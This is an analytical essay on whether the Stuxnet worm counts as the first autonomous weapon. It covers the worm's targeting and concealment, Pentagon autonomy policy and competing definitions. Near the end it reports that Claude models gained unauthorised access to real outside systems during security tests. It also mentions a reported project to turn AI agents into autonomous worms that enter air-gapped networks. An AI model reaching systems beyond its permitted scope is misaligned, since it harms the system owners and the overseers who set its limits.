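# Was Stuxnet the first autonomous weapon?

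## What did Stuxnet do without a human operator?

In April 2013, Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that the computer worm Stuxnet appeared to be the first autonomous weapon because its code, not a person, determined when to attack.

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help. Most worms harm the computers they infect, but Stuxnet used Windows computers to reach the machinery at Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant. The plant's gas centrifuges are tall cylinders that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter atoms, which are useful in reactors and bombs, from the heavier ones. Iran arranged the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers without a screen or keyboard, worked the valves and set the motor speeds. The control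 network was air-gapped (not connected to the internet), so someone had to carry malicious code in on a USB stick or laptop.

Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted building Stuxnet. Press accounts have attributed it to them since June 2012, when the *New York Times* described a joint operation code-named Olympic Games. In July 2025, CyberScoop still qualified the attribution with "reportedly".

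Under the basic definition, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Some definitions are stricter. A weapon with a human in the loop, by contrast, needs a person to approve each attack. Nobody approved Stuxnet's attacks individually. Establishing how much the code determined while running, and how much people had decided beforehand, requires examining the code itself. The two most thorough analyses of it are *Stuxnet Dossier*, which the security company Symantec last revised in February 2011, and a later study by the control-systems consultant Ralph Langner.

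### From infection to attack

Stuxnet contained two attacks. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the older, more elaborate one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, while the newer one changed the speed of their rotors. The valve attack belongs to version 0.5. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu et al.) traces that version to a sample submitted to a public malware scanner in November 2007, and its servers to November 2005. The speed attack came with three later versions, dated 22 June 2009, 1 March 2010 and 14 April 2010. These still carried the valve code, but it no longer ran. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus firm, reported the worm on 17 June 2010.

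On each new Windows computer, the worm checked several things before spreading, including whether a copy was already present and whether the date had passed a limit in its settings. Version 0.5 spread only inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens program engineers use to write instructions for controllers, so it moved when people shared those files. The later versions also copied themselves across local networks and onto USB sticks. Langner notes that they never tried random internet addresses and moved only between computers that shared a network or exchanged sticks.

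Every copy of Stuxnet searched for the Step 7 software. If a computer didn't have it, the worm used that computer to reach others but did not sabotage anything there. If the software was present, the worm placed itself between Step 7 and any attached controller and compared the equipment at the other end with its target criteria, the conditions in the code that had to be met before it would attack.

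The speed attack required a Siemens S7-315 controller with a particular communications module. The controller's configuration also had to list at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, from Vacon of Finland, Fararo Paya of Tehran, or both. The worm loaded one of two sets of instructions, depending on which maker's converters were in the majority. The code could handle up to 186 converters on one controller, in six groups of 31. That fits Langner's account of the plant, in which each S7-315 ran the 164 motors of a single cascade.

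Before attacking, the code on the controller counted readings that showed the motors turning at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second). It counted at most 60 a minute and needed about 1.1 million, which Symantec calculates would take nearly 13 days of normal running. Two hours after reaching that total, it set the drives to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then let normal operation resume. After about 27 more days of counting, it slowed them to 2 hertz and brought them back up to 1,064 over 50 minutes. The two attacks then alternated, roughly a month apart. According to Langner's figures, the first attack pushed rotors from 63,000 revolutions a minute towards 84,600, and the second slowed them towards 120. When one controller completed its count, the infected Windows computer triggered the attack on the others on the same network, so that it would disrupt several cascades at once.

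Published accounts disagree on some intervals. In her 2025 testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter puts the long wait before the 13 days. Symantec's opposite order is safer to rely on because it follows from the counter's starting value. In both versions, the timing of the attack depended on how the plant had been running, and no one had to send a signal.

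The valve attack had more conditions. It targeted a larger controller, the S7-417, which at Natanz managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code read the labels that the plant's engineers had given each device. A label had to name a module from A21 to A28 (public descriptions of Natanz mention A24, A26 and A28), one of 18 cascades, and a position that fitted the plant's layout, such as one of 15 stages. A cascade had to have 163 or 164 centrifuge valves. The code then scored each cascade on its configuration and kept the six with the highest scores. It is unclear why it kept only six. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that attacking a third of a module could damage many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

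The code then waited around 30 days for the plant to settle. Before it could attack, every cascade had to be either shut down or at least three days into a run. One cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. The auxiliary valves had to stay in the same position for 300 successive readings, but between three and seven of the first 21 had to have opened in the previous two days. Most of the pressures had to be within an expected range. Once these conditions were met, the code shut valves on most of the centrifuges so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. In Symantec's reconstruction, it attacked 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, selecting them pseudo-randomly within each stage.

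Stuxnet also hid its attacks from the plant's operators. During the valve attack, the code sent 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings in a loop to the operators' screens and any automatic alarms. The two analyses disagree about how it hid the speed attack. Symantec describes a similar playback of recorded frequencies. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and says the smaller controller could not have done it. In his account, the code suspended the plant's own program, which froze the speeds in the controller's memory at their last normal values. Rotor speed hardly varies in ordinary running, so a frozen number looked right. On both accounts, the operators had nothing on the screen to react to. Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow almost to a halt if they had taken off their ear protection.

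### What people did

Before the code could check for 33 drives from two particular makers, somebody had to find out what equipment Natanz used. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant regularly, did not know which frequency converters or which exact controllers it had. If Natanz was the target, the attackers had better intelligence than the inspectors. They also had to test the code, and Langner argues that this required a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because both attacks affect empty centrifuges quite differently. Symantec guessed that the work took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers.

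People chose the first victims too. Each copy of the worm recorded the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Between June 2009 and May 2010, the attackers struck three of the organisations once each, one twice and one three times. In the quickest case, the first machine was infected 12 hours after the code was finished. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) accepts this pattern as plausible but says the Langner Group had no access to the data and could not verify it.

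How the worm crossed the last gap into the plant is less certain. The operation reportedly used an insider. Symantec could conclude from the code only that a contractor or an insider may have brought it in, knowingly or not. Langner infers that someone had to install version 0.5 by hand or pass on an infected file. He also infers that the attackers made later versions able to copy themselves because they had lost that access, or because other firms had set up the system they now wanted to reach.

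After Stuxnet's release, its makers could monitor and update it but had little ability to direct it. Infected computers with an internet connection reported their names, their addresses and whether they had the Siemens software. Version 0.5 reported to four servers disguised as the website of a fictitious advertising agency, and later versions used two servers with football-themed names. The servers could send back new code, and copies on a local network shared the newest version, so updates could reach machines without an internet connection. Symantec detected no additional programs delivered this way, and the new versions it traced began with new rounds of infection at the targeted organisations.

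Symantec suggests, in a scenario it labels speculation, that the attackers did without an operator because of the air gap. The computers that programmed the controllers probably had no internet access, so the attackers could not count on a command getting through, and they built everything the sabotage required into the worm. McDonald and colleagues, writing later about version 0.5, hedge much less. They say the worm had to work on isolated networks and was therefore "designed to be autonomous", with less need for detailed remote control. On this explanation, the attackers made the worm autonomous because they lacked a reliable connection, not because they thought software would judge when to act better than a person.

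The missing connection also made the attack hard to stop. A removal routine could delete the worm's files from a Windows computer, but Langner found nothing in the malware that could disable code already on a controller. He writes that the attackers had no way to call off the attack except by telephoning the plant's engineers. In August 2010 Iran blocked traffic to the command servers, and from then on Stuxnet was, in his words, "all on its own, executing autonomously".

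### Safeguards, spread and damage

The attackers set limits in advance. The target criteria kept the worm from sabotaging other factories. The worm deleted its files from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers, and it was set to stop copying itself from a machine to USB sticks 21 days after infecting that machine. The 2010 versions would not install themselves after 24 June 2012, and the corresponding date for version 0.5 was 4 July 2009. The USB and date limits governed only spreading, and none of them could call off an attack already under way on a controller.

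By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet. About 60 per cent were in Iran, and the infected machines had internet addresses in more than 155 countries. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec counted only machines able to contact the command servers and didn't begin monitoring that traffic until July 2010. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Stuxnet reached millions of machines, but that nobody knows the exact number.

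Langner attributes Stuxnet's spread abroad to contractors who carried infected laptops from Natanz to their other clients, whose remote connections then took the worm to other countries. Symantec's records show that the worm started at the five organisations and moved outward, probably through their business partners. These explanations are compatible, and both count against a popular account in which a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz. In that account, an engineer's laptop caught the worm from an infected controller and released it when the engineer later went online. Langner says this cannot have happened, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that spreads. It remains unclear how many of the infections abroad ever passed through Natanz, since the worm began among firms with ties to the plant and could have spread from them without entering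 it.

The damage is harder to establish than the spread. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. Albright and colleagues judged, on some good evidence, that Stuxnet could have been the cause. An official from a government that tracked the programme had told them in 2008 that the centrifuge's nominal frequency was 1,064 hertz, the exact value in the code, and 1,410 hertz is near the speed at which the rotor flies apart. But they could not confirm that Natanz used either make of drive, and they calculated that 15 minutes was probably too short for the rotors to reach full speed, though the speeds the rotors did reach might still have broken them. These centrifuges also often broke without sabotage. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* gives a failure rate of about 10 per cent a year, or some 870 centrifuges a year for a plant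 of that size. The loss of so many in a few months stood out, most visibly in one module, where operators had disconnected 11 of 18 cascades by February 2010.

In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", but he did not name Stuxnet. Van Dine (2017) treats it as settled that the worm caused the breakages. Langner, who knows the code better than most, is more cautious. He points out that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

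Estimates of the setback also vary. Langner puts it at two years. The Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in Iran Times, later found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

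## Who called Stuxnet the first autonomous weapon, and why?

Healey made the claim in *Stuxnet and the Dawn of Algorithmic Warfare* (Healey, 2013), which the *Huffington Post* published on 16 April 2013, nearly three years after the worm's discovery. The Atlantic Council reposted the article. It mentions a Pentagon directive of 21 November 2012 as recent, which fits that publication date. The *New York Times* had already published its account of Operation Olympic Games, and Healey treated it as fact that the United States and Israel had created Stuxnet.

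### Healey's argument

Healey wrote that Stuxnet "appears to be" the first autonomous weapon because it had an algorithm, "not a human hand, pulling the trigger". Healey also wrote that people had expected autonomous warfare to arrive as an armed drone or a humanoid robot rather than as software.

He used "appears" twice more about the lack of a human in the loop, and said he was cautious because details of Olympic Games were hard to come by. The analyses of the code support his tentative view that no human was in the loop. Both attack routines started in response to conditions in the plant, not to a command.

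Healey's claim is that Stuxnet was the first autonomous weapon anyone used, not the first anyone built. He wrote, without hedging, that engineers had already built weapons that could engage targets on their own, but that militaries had chosen not to enable the feature because they were uncomfortable letting a machine decide whom to kill and what to destroy. He gave no examples, and his claim would be false if a military had used even one earlier weapon with the feature switched on.

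Healey gave three reasons why Stuxnet's makers were confident enough to release it without a human in the loop. They had engineered and tested it to destroy only equipment that met exacting criteria, and such equipment existed only inside Iran's nuclear facilities. The worm was working in a closed network, so they had no reason to expect it to escape. It would also deactivate itself if something went wrong or they lost contact with it.

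Of these, the code strongly supports only the target criteria. The makers released the later versions outside the plant, so they can't have relied on a closed network to contain them. The self-deactivation was also weaker than Healey thought, because the expiry dates limited the worm's spread but not the sabotage.

Healey nevertheless judged the makers' trust in the worm "largely justified". Stuxnet spread around the world but caused no physical damage outside Iran, only work for antivirus companies and system administrators. He conceded that other virus writers had got into trouble with the US Department of Justice for this kind of nuisance, but considered it tiny compared with the usual effects of military force. He even congratulated whoever had built Stuxnet so carefully that it made "the correct autonomous decisions".

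Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, had said that Stuxnet crossed the Rubicon, meaning that it was the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction. CISAC's *Stuxnet*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, uses "first" in a similar sense in its subtitle, "The world's first cyber weapon". Healey thought Stuxnet's lack of a human in the loop might prove far more important in the long run. Defending against autonomous weapons might require autonomous defences, and he could not see where that would end. He thought the Americans had taken care, but he questioned whether Russian or Chinese developers would. He also objected that officials were making these choices in a rush and in secret, and that only people with the highest clearances had a say. He therefore called for a public debate on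 whether and when cyber weapons should decide on their own to destroy.

That conclusion depends on Stuxnet having been autonomous, but the case for a debate about code would be about as strong even if a missile had been the first autonomous weapon decades earlier. The Atlantic Council also published a shortened version, *Should the U.S. use autonomous cyber weapons?* (Healey), which kept the claim and the three grounds for confidence but left out Healey's verdict that the confidence was largely justified and his worry about Russia and China.

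### What the Pentagon directive allowed

Healey used the directive to argue that the Pentagon had set limits on autonomous robots but not on autonomous code. He was right that the directive exempted code, but he overstated its limits on robots.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes Directive 3000.09, signed by then Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter, as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The review, published on 15 April 2013, says that such weapons "do not yet exist". Healey's article, published a day later, said that one had apparently already been used in Iran.

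Healey reads the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) as letting autonomous weapons use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (force that does not kill or work by physical impact). A trained operator would then have to be in the loop for any decision that might harm people. The directive does permit autonomous weapons to use such force against equipment, with some forms of electronic attack as an example, but Healey added the word "only". Another clause lets human-supervised weapons select and attack targets other than people to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that clause does not restrict them to non-lethal force.

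Any other use needs the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. They must confirm, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon has passed a legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive all of these requirements except the legal review. The directive therefore sets up an approval procedure for lethal autonomous weapons, but does not ban them or require a human in the loop for every decision that might kill.

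Six days after Carter signed the directive, Gubrud (2012) argued in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the policy presumed the United States would develop, deploy and use autonomous weapons. Gubrud had an interest in reading the directive as permissive, since the piece was for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted a broad ban. But on this point the text supports Gubrud's reading better than Healey's.

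The Pentagon's definition also differs from Healey's. The directive's glossary uses the basic definition, under which an autonomous weapon both selects and attacks its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, but its software may still control when to fire. So under the Pentagon's definition, software that decides when to fire doesn't make a weapon autonomous unless the weapon also selects the target.

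Healey was right that the directive exempts cyber weapons. It does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", or to mines, unguided munitions and unarmed drones. He went a little too far in calling Stuxnet "just such an exception", since the worm predates the directive by years. But Stuxnet does show what the exemption leaves unregulated. Physical weapons under the directive must come with clear procedures for operators to deactivate them. If they cannot finish an engagement in the time the commander intended, they must break it off or ask for human input. Once Stuxnet's code had reached a controller, its makers could not deactivate it, or make it break off the attack or ask for human input.

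*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard's 2017 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites people familiar with the drafting who said that the Pentagon left out cyber for practical reasons, not because it had decided that software cannot be an autonomous weapon. They said that dealing with the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy the Pentagon urgently needed for its robots. Vignard's informants are anonymous, but the wording of the directive fits their account. Its drafters wrote of "autonomous" cyberspace systems, which they had no reason to do if they thought software could not be autonomous.

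The Pentagon had ten years to address cyber operations before it reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, but it kept the exemption, so haste explains the 2012 omission better than the 2023 one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", an exclusion that DefenseScoop (2023) singled out as notable.

The rest of the policy changed only modestly. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version did not radically change the old one. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, reached a similar view of the review process in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The policy now states that autonomous weapons require senior approval by default, but its exceptions still include non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Scharre also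 points to a new requirement that a weapon complete its attacks within a geographic area as well as a timeframe. A worm that spread as widely as Stuxnet would have had trouble meeting that requirement, but the policy exempts worms from it.

The 2023 version appears to be current. In July 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still argued that the definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

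The exemption may soon cover much more capable software than Stuxnet. InternetUA's *Втрата контролю* ("Loss of Control", October 2026) described an American military project named ECHOTRIBBLE. It would turn commercial AI agents into worms that find new vulnerabilities on their own, enter air-gapped networks and work with minimal human supervision. The Ukrainian site was relaying another outlet's summary of a report in The Intercept, so the details may be unreliable. If they are right, the Pentagon is planning the kind of weapon Healey wanted the public to debate, and the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons does not cover it.

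### Who else made the claim?

Healey seems to have been nearly alone in calling Stuxnet the first autonomous weapon. Other writers called it autonomous, or the first of some other kind.

*Vanity Fair* compared Stuxnet to a self-directed drone in 2011. The comparison implies autonomy but doesn't show that Stuxnet was the first autonomous weapon.

The national security blog emptywheel linked Stuxnet to the directive's exemption before Healey did, on 28 November 2012, a week after Carter signed the directive. emptywheel's *Are Escaped Zoo Animals Autonomous?* (2012) takes its title from the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger, who had described the worm as breaking out of Natanz like a zoo animal that had found the keys to its cage. The blogger thought the image apt, since viruses do spread themselves, and objected that the Pentagon was exempting such software even though the United States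 had already lost control of one "semi-autonomous" operation. The post does not call Stuxnet the first autonomous weapon, and it is about a different kind of autonomy from the one Healey meant. The blogger was worried that the worm had spread where its makers did not want it, relying on an account of the escape that Langner rejects, while Healey was writing about the worm's ability to attack without further human approval.

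An undated interview with Big Think comes closest to Healey. The speaker describes a shift in which people send a weapon into the world "to then make its own decisions", says that roboticists think of this as autonomy, and gives Stuxnet as the example. The speaker also says Stuxnet went out on a mission "in a way no previous weapon has done", to find one target and harm nothing else. This claim of novelty is about how the worm looked for a single target, and the speaker does not call Stuxnet the first autonomous weapon.

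Eric Messinger's *Is it Possible to Ban Autonomous Weapons in Cyberwar?*, published on the legal site Just Security, never mentions Stuxnet. Messinger applies the Pentagon's definition to software and concludes that an autonomous cyber weapon would include malware that finds and exploits weaknesses in enemy networks by itself. He mostly expects such weapons in the medium term. He argues that cyber defences already work automatically and faster than people can follow, so attackers will need autonomous software to get past them. A ban on autonomous weapons that extended to cyberspace would then come close to a ban on cyberwar, while a ban that exempted cyberspace would raise the question of why malware may kill autonomously when a drone may not. Stuxnet would have been an obvious example if he had thought it autonomous, but he doesn't deny that it was.

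In *Forget Killer Robots*, a 2018 article for the science magazine Undark, Jeremy Hsu warns that highly autonomous cyber weapons are already in use and cites Stuxnet as one example of the damage they do. But he dates the first fully autonomous weapon to the 1980s, when the US Navy briefly deployed an anti-ship missile that could hunt and attack ships on its own. If he is right about the missile, Healey was wrong that militaries had always left this feature switched off.

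Hsu's interviewees also suggest that Healey's call had led to little debate. Scott Borg, director of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, complained that governments were using cyber weapons without the public discussion that could lead to agreed policies. The law professor Kenneth Anderson had asked in 2016 why there was no campaign to "Ban Killer Apps" like the one against killer robots.

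By September 2026, Stuxnet had become a reference point for fears about AI. In *Stuxnet Versus Skynet*, an article for the news site Truthdig, Flatley (2026) suggests that "supercharged digital attack worms" like the one released against Iran may be enough to cause an AI apocalypse, even without conscious machines. Neither the headline nor the summary describes Stuxnet as autonomous or first.

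## Did Stuxnet select its own targets?

Stuxnet's makers chose to attack Natanz, and once the worm was inside, it found the right controllers by itself. Neither point is much disputed, but people disagree about which one counts as selecting a target. People did the selecting if it means choosing what to attack, but the code did if it means picking out a particular machine and attacking it. Healey's argument about timing doesn't settle this, since even a semi-autonomous weapon may control when it fires.

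### Homing munitions, loitering munitions and mines

Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that Stuxnet had "a tremendous amount of autonomy", but he calls it "highly constrained". He compares the worm to a homing munition, a weapon that steers itself to a target a person has already chosen. "A human chooses the target and Stuxnet conducts the attack," he writes. The constraints he lists are the target criteria, the limit on spreading by USB stick, and a date on which he says the worm would erase itself. The date actually limited only its spread.

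Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explain in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* why they do not count homing munitions as autonomous. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch and start with no data about the particular aircraft they will hit. Such a missile flies to a point in the sky, switches on its sensor and steers towards whatever fits. The pilot has to make sure only the intended aircraft are in view at that moment. The missile can't search for long before it runs out of fuel, so it is useless unless the pilot already knows of a specific target.

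A loitering munition's sensor may be no better than a homing missile's, but the munition can search a wide area for any target in a general class, such as radars or tanks. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars, a homing missile that stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and a loitering munition that stays up for at least 2.7 hours. They consider the loitering munition autonomous because whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

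Stuxnet resembles both loitering and homing weapons. It searched for months across at least 100,000 computers, which is much more like loitering, yet it sabotaged only the kind of plant its makers had in mind. A pilot controls a homing missile by limiting where and when it searches. Stuxnet's makers let the worm search almost anywhere, but they specified the target so exactly that, as far as anyone knows, only Natanz matched. Scharre's comparison is right about who chose the target, but it understates how freely the worm searched.

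If Iran had built a second plant to the same design and an infected laptop had reached it, Stuxnet would have attacked that plant too, even though nobody had chosen it as a target. A homing missile can also hit the wrong thing, but only within the small area its sensor covers.

Landmines are a poorer comparison. People who lay a mine usually know where it is but not who will set it off, whereas Stuxnet's makers knew what it would attack but not where all its copies were. Scharre and Horowitz say that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out because they are simple, predictable and don't move. Stuxnet was predictable in what it would sabotage, but it was complex and it spread.

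### Nobody approved the attack

The best reply to Scharre is that the makers left a great deal to the code. They released the later versions at five organisations and could not tell which laptop or USB stick would carry a copy into the plant, which controller it would reach first, or when. Nobody approved an attack on a particular controller, and nobody could stop the code once it was there. In Scharre and Horowitz's terms, the human was "out of the loop", meaning unable to intervene.

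The code also made some choices inside the plant, where the valve attack picked cascades by score and centrifuges pseudo-randomly. No person had singled out those centrifuges. If each cascade or centrifuge is a separate target, the code selected which targets to attack.

Nobody approved Stuxnet's individual attacks, but a person can choose a target without approving the final strike. Nobody can recall a fire-and-forget missile, and a cruise missile can fly for hours while the people who launched it have no current view of the target. Scharre and Horowitz still classify these weapons as semi-autonomous because a person decided what they should hit.

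Their definition also allows a person to choose a group of targets. One of their examples is a bomb that releases several smaller munitions over a group of tanks. Each munition homes in on a tank by itself, but the person who dropped the bomb chose the group. Stuxnet's choice among the cascades at Natanz looks similar. The makers wanted to damage the plant's centrifuges and had no obvious reason to care which ones broke. It therefore makes more sense to treat the plant as the target than any single centrifuge, in which case people selected the target.

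Healey's claim also depends on what "select" means. If finding and recognising a target is enough, homing munitions select their targets too. Scharre and Horowitz point out that autonomous weapons would then have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century by 2015. Under that definition, Stuxnet could count as an autonomous weapon, but it would not be the first.

### Five tests

Other definitions depend less on who chose the target. *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (Anderson, 2016) requires artificial intelligence as well as active targeting. Vignard requires machine learning. Mike Walker, who ran an automated hacking contest for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre that truly autonomous software must create its own knowledge. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader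 definition, based mainly on whether a person approves each attack.

| Test | What makes a weapon autonomous | Verdict on Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | It selects its targets as well as attacking them | Semi-autonomous, because people selected Natanz |
| Scharre and Horowitz | It attacks specific targets that no person has decided on | Semi-autonomous, because people decided on a specific group of machines |
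| Anderson | It uses AI and actively "undertakes" to target | Not autonomous, because it targeted actively but without AI |
| Vignard and Walker | It uses machine learning (Vignard) or creates new knowledge (Walker) | Automated, because it did neither |
| Nayak and colleagues | It picks targets and actions within limits set by a state, without live human approval | Autonomous |

Only Nayak and colleagues classify Stuxnet themselves. The other classifications come from applying each test to what the code did. The directive applies only by analogy, because the Pentagon exempted cyber weapons from it.

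The first two verdicts are not independent, because Scharre led the drafting of the directive and then helped write the 2015 definition. He and Horowitz say the usual wording, "select and engage", essentially matches the Pentagon's. They reworded it because some critics argued that a homing munition's sensor "selects" a target. Their version depends on what a person decided before launch, which makes it harder to argue that Stuxnet selected a controller merely by finding it.

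### Does an autonomous weapon need AI?

Anderson's requirement comes from the law of war. A landmine reacts to a footstep and nobody can aim it, so in his view it does not "undertake" to target anything. He thinks AI raises a different legal problem because people may trust a machine to target lawfully when it can't. Unlike a mine, Stuxnet actively searched for its target. But the published analyses describe counters, thresholds and a scoring rule, all of which people had fixed in advance, and none of these is AI in the sense that worries Anderson.

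He also argues that cyber weapons may often be more autonomous than robots, because they may have to adapt their behaviour as they select and attack targets, and because they can copy themselves, which robots can't. Stuxnet copied itself but did not adapt, so it fits only part of his argument.

Anderson argues that autonomy belongs to particular functions rather than to a whole weapon, and that people always have some role, if only as designers and programmers. A weapon might steer itself to a target but need a person to supply the target list. Stuxnet spread, recognised equipment, timed the sabotage and hid it without an operator, but it did not choose Natanz or work out how to break a centrifuge. A function-by-function account describes the worm better than a yes or no does. Judging Healey's claim still requires a yes or no, however, and under most definitions the answer depends on whether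 the weapon chooses its target.

Vignard's test gives a clearer answer. Stuxnet was automated: it carried out fixed rules written in advance, without learning or devising new methods.

Walker's test gives the same answer. In his contest, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, computers searched each other's software for unknown flaws, then exploited or repaired them without human help. He thought this was the first time software had been truly autonomous. Stuxnet could not find new flaws itself. People had found the four it used, which the software's developers did not know about, and had written the code to exploit them.

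Both tests measure how sophisticated the software is, which Scharre and Horowitz treat as separate from who controls it. A mine is very simple and has nobody in the loop, while a weapon that used machine learning could still need a person to approve every shot. Stuxnet's failure on these tests is good evidence that it followed its makers' rules, but not that anyone was supervising the attack.

### Definitions that include Stuxnet

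Writers on cyber operations often use broader definitions. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) defines an autonomous computer system as software that chooses particular actions without specific prior human approval. Stuxnet fits this definition if following a rule counts as choosing, since nobody approved the individual attacks.

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), a volume from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, Liivoja and Väljataga call Stuxnet an autonomous cyber capability because it needed human help to get into the plant's computer system but no real-time instructions after that. Citing Healey, they add that it was "arguably" the first highly autonomous weapon. They accept that Stuxnet was autonomous but question whether software counts as a weapon.

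Such definitions are too broad, since they include much ordinary malware. Liivoja and Väljataga themselves say that cyber capabilities tend towards autonomy because people program them ahead of time. Scharre makes a similar point about any program that copies itself, and gives the Internet Worm of 1988 as an example. If running without instructions is enough to make software autonomous, Stuxnet was autonomous but far from the first.

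Nayak and colleagues use a narrower definition, which also requires the software to select its own targets. They exclude the SolarWinds hack and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid because people directed the actions in both. They include Stuxnet but do not explain how it chose its targets and actions. The best evidence that it chose them itself would be that it scored cascades and chose between two sets of instructions for the speed attack. In both cases the code applied a rule to options that people had already written, so Stuxnet meets this definition only if that counts as choosing.

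### How much control did people have?

Nayak and colleagues also try to measure meaningful human control, the standard that people must understand, direct and be able to stop an attack. They score each operation from 0 to 1 on how well the state understood the system, could predict it, could override it, had time to intervene and could audit it afterwards. They then weight the five scores in that order and add them up. For Stuxnet:

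0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.44

Their threshold is 0.875, about twice as high. It assumes an 85 per cent chance that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and a minimum ratio of military advantage to harm of 15:

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.875

Nayak and colleagues call the weights, scores and threshold values illustrative and did not fit them to data. No court has adopted a ratio of 15. Of the 11 real operations they examined, Stuxnet has the second-highest score, well above the 0.23 they give NotPetya, a destructive worm that caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

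The 0.55 for predictability looks too low. Under the paper's own scoring guide, a system earns 1 if people could list its targets in advance and 0 if its target selection was opaque to them. Stuxnet's makers had specified the equipment it would sabotage in great detail. They could not have listed every computer it would infect, which might justify a middling score, but an infected office computer was only a route to that equipment.

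Secrecy may also have lowered Stuxnet's score. Nayak and colleagues use the lower score where public reports lack information, and Stuxnet's makers have published nothing about what they knew. This practice makes it easier to reach the paper's finding that every real operation falls short, although Nayak and colleagues say it works against that finding.

A predictability score of 1 would raise Stuxnet's total to only 0.55. Full marks on everything except override would raise it to 0.79, still below the threshold. The override score of 0.29 may be too high, since Langner found no way to disable the code once it was on a controller. If predictability were 1 and override 0, the total would be 0.47, close to its original total.

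The choice of target affects the result more. If Natanz counted as a military site and the chance of hitting something civilian were below about 23 per cent, the threshold would fall below Stuxnet's score of 0.44. But Stuxnet would still fail, because Nayak and colleagues also require a system to pass on each of the five points separately, and the minimum for override is 0.93 whatever the target.

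That failure concerns stopping the attack rather than choosing its target. People can choose a target precisely and then lose the ability to call off the attack, which is roughly what happened with Stuxnet. The low score supports Healey's concern about the missing human in the loop, but it is weak evidence that the worm selected its own targets.

### Fixed code and AI agents

Scharre wrote in 2018 that malware was still static, meaning that it could spread and hide but could not modify itself, and any updates came from people. That was true of Stuxnet, whose makers chose its target and methods before release. AI agents can now work out their own methods as they go. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described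 a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models were not weapons, and they had been given a hacking exercise, but they found their own ways into systems that nobody had meant them to attack. Stuxnet could not devise a new attack if the ones its makers had written failed.

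## Was it a weapon, and did autonomous weapons exist before it?

Stuxnet is usually called a weapon because it broke machines. Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, argues that earlier cyber attacks had only stolen, disrupted or altered information, whereas Stuxnet did physical damage, as weapons always have. Singer compares Stuxnet, which hurt no one, with Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear research site, which used sixteen 2,000-pound bombs and killed eleven people.

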